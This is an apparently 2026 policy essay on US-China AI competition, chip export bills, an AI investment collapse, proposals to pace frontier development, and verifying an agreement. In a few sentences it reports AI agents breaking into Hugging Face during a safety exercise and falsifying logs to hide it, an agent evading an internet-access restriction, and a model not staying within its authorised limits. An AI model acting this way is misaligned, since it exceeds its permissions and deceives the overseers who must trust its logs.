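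The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also describes a fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, which is not one of the three the chairman approved. The table combines the article's account with Eastland's.

| Bill | Main change | Likely effect in a glut |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress more say over changes to the rules | A president could not easily relax the limits to help chip makers |
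| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smugglers would find it harder to buy chips from failing companies |
| Match Act | Pushes allies to limit sales and servicing of chip-making equipment | Little at first, then slower growth in Chinese chip production |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department authority over rented compute abroad | The November rule would have a firmer legal basis |

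Chip tracking might come too late for a crash in 2027, because the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gives the government up to a year to require it. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill also allows "periodic" inspections, which a dishonest owner could prepare for by moving chips. The final bill may differ, and the Commerce Department could act before the deadline.

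In 2025 the chip industry defeated the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers the right to buy advanced chips before Chinese customers. That right made sense in a shortage, but in a glut American customers would have all the chips they wanted, so it would keep very few chips out of China.

### Tighten, hold or loosen

Supporters of tighter controls can argue that a collapse would make each exported chip matter more. If public money kept Chinese developers solvent while American ones cut back, compute would be one of the few remaining American advantages. Better enforcement would be especially important because a crash would increase the risk of smuggling. The argument applies less to the Match Act, because limits on chipmaking equipment take years to affect the number of chips China can make.

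Tighter controls would also reduce sales for chip and equipment makers when they were least able to absorb the loss. The loss would be small for Nvidia, which already expects no revenue from China. It could be much larger for the Dutch equipment maker ASML, which expects to get about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China. A new limit on equipment would hurt an allied company more than an American one, and might make other governments less willing to cooperate.

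The reasons to keep the present rules are mainly practical. The November rule is only weeks old, and nobody knows how much compute rental it will prevent. Its effects will be hard to measure if Congress changes the law and the market collapses at the same time. China has promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule, and could choose stronger ones if Washington added more restrictions. But the present rules would probably stop less smuggling during a chip glut.

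Huang argues for allowing some sales to China within national security limits. He says these sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. In a Townhall opinion article, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman adds that foreign sales help pay for the next generation of American chips. That argument would be stronger in a downturn, when chip makers would have less money coming from within the US.

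The former congressman supports his argument with the history of satellites. In 1998 he voted to put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same danger in AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

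The comparison is reasonable over ten years or more but less convincing over the next two or three, because China still cannot make enough advanced chips. China has been trying to replace American chips under both stricter and looser export rules. Sales of American chips would probably add to Chinese compute much faster than they would slow Huawei.

If the US government's main worry were that chip makers would cut research, it could buy some of their unsold chips for public use. A $10 billion purchase would bring in as much revenue as $10 billion of sales to China, and the compute would go to American researchers. Taxpayers would pay for it, and chip makers' shareholders would get some of the benefit. The government could limit that benefit by bidding well below boom prices, since in a glut it might be one of the few large buyers left.

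## American choices about slowing AI development

A collapse in AI investment would slow American research without the political effort that pacing requires, but it would not necessarily slow the same research. A collapse would slow the companies that ran out of money, while pacing would slow the work that developers or governments thought too dangerous, even if investors were eager to pay for it.

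### How a market slowdown differs from a chosen one

Investors sell shares because they expect lower profits, which has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. On 5 November, AMD shares fell 17.3% and CoreWeave shares 9.8%, but Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell 2% to 4% each, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). AMD and CoreWeave supply compute and do not develop frontier models. A long freeze in financing would likewise slow specialist developers before Google or Meta, even if the specialists were more careful.

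A company short of money may also cut safety work. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, including 50 who work on safety, and lays off half of the safety researchers and half of the others. It then has 25 people to check models that are as capable as before. The number could be lower if managers protect the teams that bring in revenue.

Keeping some of this work going would cost very little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in less than five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

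A collapse in AI investment would not impose a common limit on developers. If one developer stopped training large models, another with money could rent its chips and hire its staff. A pacing agreement would require both developers to hold back.

The slowdown could also end abruptly. Suppose a developer cannot afford a larger training run for two years, then spends the same amount as it did on its last one. If each year chips become 30% more cost-effective and methods become three times as efficient, the new run would have about 15 times as much effective compute (1.3² × 3²). A single release would then deliver a year of progress at the boom's pace, with no intermediate models to test. The jump would be smaller if the shortage of compute had also slowed the search for better methods.

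### Why it might help anyway

A deep collapse could still delay AI development by a useful amount. If compute stayed flat and progress ran at 41% of its former pace, a capability that had been a year away would take about 29 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The 17-month delay would fall within that range, but safety research would still need funding during that time.

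A crash might also weaken companies and investors that resist regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its donors would have less to give after a crash, and companies asking Washington for help would find it harder to refuse conditions on that help.

But politicians may be less willing to regulate an industry that is losing money, and a government that blames regulation for falling share prices will probably want less of it. The Standard reported that by 20 November the seven largest American technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, after his trip to China that month, that he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy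 trillions of dollars of value".

### The proposals from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned in a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said governments and companies might need to buy time, but each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reproduced by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Competition with China is therefore part of the statement's explanation of why nobody can slow alone. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the means for a coordinated slowdown, a more modest request than an immediate one.

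More than 1,100 people had signed by 30 July, including Amodei, and the total later passed 1,300. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main objections. Critics said that the signatories were naive about China, that regulation might protect the largest companies from competition, and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

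The last objection is fair when applied to the companies' leaders, who can delay their own models, but it is weaker when applied to the industry as a whole, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to a competitor that continues.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of his reasons was that AI systems had begun helping to build their successors. The other was that in July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it.

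He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check how it trained and tested its models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

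Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he attaches conditions to this plan: tighter limits on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too.

Critics disagree with Amodei for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages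 others to race, even if Anthropic also encourages them to copy its safety practices.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei does not adequately support his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A small advantage in frontier models would not automatically give China military control, because factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Bauschard also asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

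Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has already called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese officials have good reason to read the plan that way, because it combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their models and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. A finance freeze would not create such a requirement.

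### Pauses, the White House accord and Trump's refusal

Some developers had already paused part of their work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took a two-week break from training its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

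OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

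These pauses show that a developer can stop valuable work without waiting for China or running out of money. But they were narrow and mostly short. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. Each company chose its own limits and could decide when to resume, so its competitors remained free to carry on.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could meet all three commitments without delaying a model, although a good auditor might give its directors reasons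 to delay one.

Trump has rejected a general slowdown. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). His main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November.

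However, he has not rejected every rule. On the same trip he said that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later spoke of "joint guardrails". These statements are consistent if he would accept light safety rules that apply to both countries. He seems unlikely to accept a limit on how fast American models improve.

Some members of Congress want much stronger limits on AI development. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump could veto such a law even after Democrats take control of Congress.

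| Position in 2026 | What it would slow | Where China comes in |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Automated AI research, once governments have the means | Competition keeps every country from slowing alone |
| Amodei's essay | Growth in the capabilities of frontier models | China must not overtake, so chip limits should tighten |
| Developers' own pauses | Particular training runs, tests and releases | Hardly at all |
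| White House accord | Nothing directly | Not in its main terms |
| President Trump | Nothing that would cost much | The United States must win, but can share some safety rules with China |

### Whether slowing would hand China the lead

Alexander wrote his 2025 article to answer the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race with China. He says the United States has ten times as much compute as China, an advantage he considers worth one to two years. The rules he discusses would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

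He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the cost to about 1% of the total. He adds another 1% for possible future rules, such as outside audits and location tracking for chips. The combined 2% would reduce a 10-to-one advantage to 9.8 to one.

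Alexander allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there could be ten such burdens. If each added 10% to costs, together they would multiply the cost of training by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) and reduce the advantage to less than four to one. But he argues that export policy matters far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with it. Large legal chip sales could cut the ratio to about two to one.

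Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, similarly told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

Alexander's argument is convincing for the rules he describes, but it has two weaknesses as an argument about slowing down. First, he measures most of the burden in money, although a required delay could matter more. If developers had to wait three months before releasing each model, they might spend little extra but lose three months of a seven-month lead in released products. They would lose less in research, because they could train the next model while they waited. Second, most estimates put the American lead in models at only about four to eight months, not the one to two years that Alexander infers from compute, because Chinese developers learn from American work.

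His estimate also depends on the American advantage in compute, which a fall in spending would shrink. Suppose the advantage starts at ten to one and China's compute grows 90% a year, close to the Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027. The table shows what happens if American compute grows as fast, half as fast or not at all.

| Growth in American compute per year | Advantage after one year | After two years | After two years, with safety costs of 2% |
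|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| 45% | 7.6 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| None | 5.3 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

The collapse causes nearly all of the decline in the American advantage, and the safety rules add little to it. The rules could take a larger share of a poorer company's budget, because some of their costs are fixed. If a company cut its training budget by three-quarters and its safety costs stayed the same, those costs would rise from 2% of the budget to 8%. In the middle case, the American advantage after two years would then be 5.4 to one. The United States would therefore keep an advantage under cheap safety rules even in a severe downturn, though it would have less room for expensive ones.

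The pacing Amodei wants would delay American models by a year or two. If Chinese developers did not also delay theirs, the United States would lose its whole lead. Anthropic claims that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and chip smuggling, which helps explain why Amodei makes those steps conditions of the delay. But the delay he wants is about as long as that lead and would use up nearly all of it.

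The Trump administration also objects to slowing down because of cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Bessent says that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so not all of these attacks come from Chinese models. Strong models do help defenders find weaknesses in software, but a developer could give defenders a model while delaying its general release.

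Alexander thinks safety rules might even help the United States compete. Tighter data-centre security makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and chip tracking makes smuggling harder. American restraint could also strengthen Chinese officials who want more caution. The evidence is better for the first two benefits than for the third, because physical obstacles hinder theft and smuggling whatever Beijing thinks of American intentions.

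### What the US-China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both official texts, which match closely except that the Chinese version uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI".

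The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say in the announcement when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

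The governments had promised another exchange by November, and Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November appears to have taken its place. Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI and did not want AI to carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

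In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but is easier to deny. Neither slows AI development, because a government could keep a human in charge of every weapon while its companies trained larger models.

China's account is similar in tone. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

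China has made broader proposals elsewhere. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for testing AI according to its level of risk and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. These plans would give developing countries a larger voice and fit China's support for open models, but they would not limit frontier training.

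Chinese researchers follow the American debate about the pace of AI development. Fudan University in Shanghai published an account of an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, noting its strict conditions. This is evidence of interest among academics, but it does not show that the Chinese government supports the idea.

Any serious agreement would probably have to cover chips. Beijing wants Washington to relax its chip controls, but American supporters of pacing want to tighten them. Washington could offer some chips in return for limits on how China used them, but only if it could verify that China was complying. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that current relations allow.

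### What the two countries could check

The largest data centres are the easiest to monitor. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, and its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Inspectors with access to electricity meters could also tell whether it was running. A cluster of 750 H100s needs only about one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

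Advanced chips are harder to check but can still be counted. Each country would declare how many it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare a random sample of serial numbers with the chips on site. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁵⁹).

Sampling inspections work only if the declaration of chips is complete, because inspectors cannot sample a chip that is not on the list. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. China would also have to open the records of its own chip factories, since American sales figures do not cover Huawei's output.

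A full count of a country's chips would not show what they were being used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would check the saved records against it. A country would have to let foreign inspectors test its most valuable computers, or trust equipment that both sides had examined. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything like that.

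Better methods would be the hardest thing to limit. Researchers can discover them in small experiments and keep them secret, so a limit on large training runs would slow progress without stopping it.

The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States. The two recommendations are compatible because a government can prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could test some of these verification methods first, though Beijing would probably not trust an American company's evaluator.

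A collapse in AI investment would make an agreement to slow AI development easier to verify in one way, because companies would build fewer new sites for inspectors to find. But bankrupt owners would sell their chips to new owners, so records would go out of date faster. An agreement would also have to cover idle chips, because a data centre that uses no power during a crash can start training again soon after its owner finds a customer.

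### Four choices in three kinds of downturn

The United States could choose not to slow AI development, slow it alone, slow it only while China does the same, or seek a verified agreement. The table gives the likely result of each choice, depending on where AI spending drops.

| American choice | Both countries' spending falls | Only American spending falls | Only Chinese spending falls |
|---|---|---|---|
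| No slowing | Both slow for lack of money and speed up when it returns | The lead shrinks, and safety work may shrink too | The lead grows |
| Slowing alone | Costs less than in a boom, but public money could help China recover first | Costs the most, because it adds to the market's effect | Costs the least, while Chinese finance stays weak |
| Slowing if China does | Cheap for both, but hard to tell restraint from lack of money | China has less reason to accept | Easy for China to accept, but it may give up little |
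| Verified agreement | Best chance to agree limits before spending recovers | Valuable to Washington, but on worse terms | Attractive to Beijing, because it would restrain the stronger side |

A conditional slowdown would require the least sacrifice if spending fell in both countries, since neither would be giving up much that it could still afford to do. But Chinese developers that had stopped large training runs for lack of money could appear to be keeping a promise, then resume as soon as the state or investors paid. A useful agreement would therefore set limits that still applied after funding recovered, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

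The choice is hardest if spending falls only in the United States. The market would already be slowing American developers, so a further limit would gain less time than it would in a boom and give up more of the American lead. Washington would do better to protect safety research and testing, keep cheap safety rules, and offer China a verified limit on the most dangerous work. Frudd reports that Trump believes the United States is well ahead, but Trump would have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint as that lead shrank. As the trust game suggested, Beijing might still agree if it feared the technology more than it wanted to win.

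If only Chinese spending fell, the United States would have the most room to slow on its own. If American developers started seven months ahead and Chinese progress halved for a year, they would finish the year 13 months ahead at full speed, measured at the former pace of progress. They would be ten months ahead if they slowed by a quarter, and still seven months ahead if they slowed by half. Chinese developers would probably keep copying American work, so the actual lead would be smaller. The US government would also need to watch for new Chinese public funding before promising to slow for longer.
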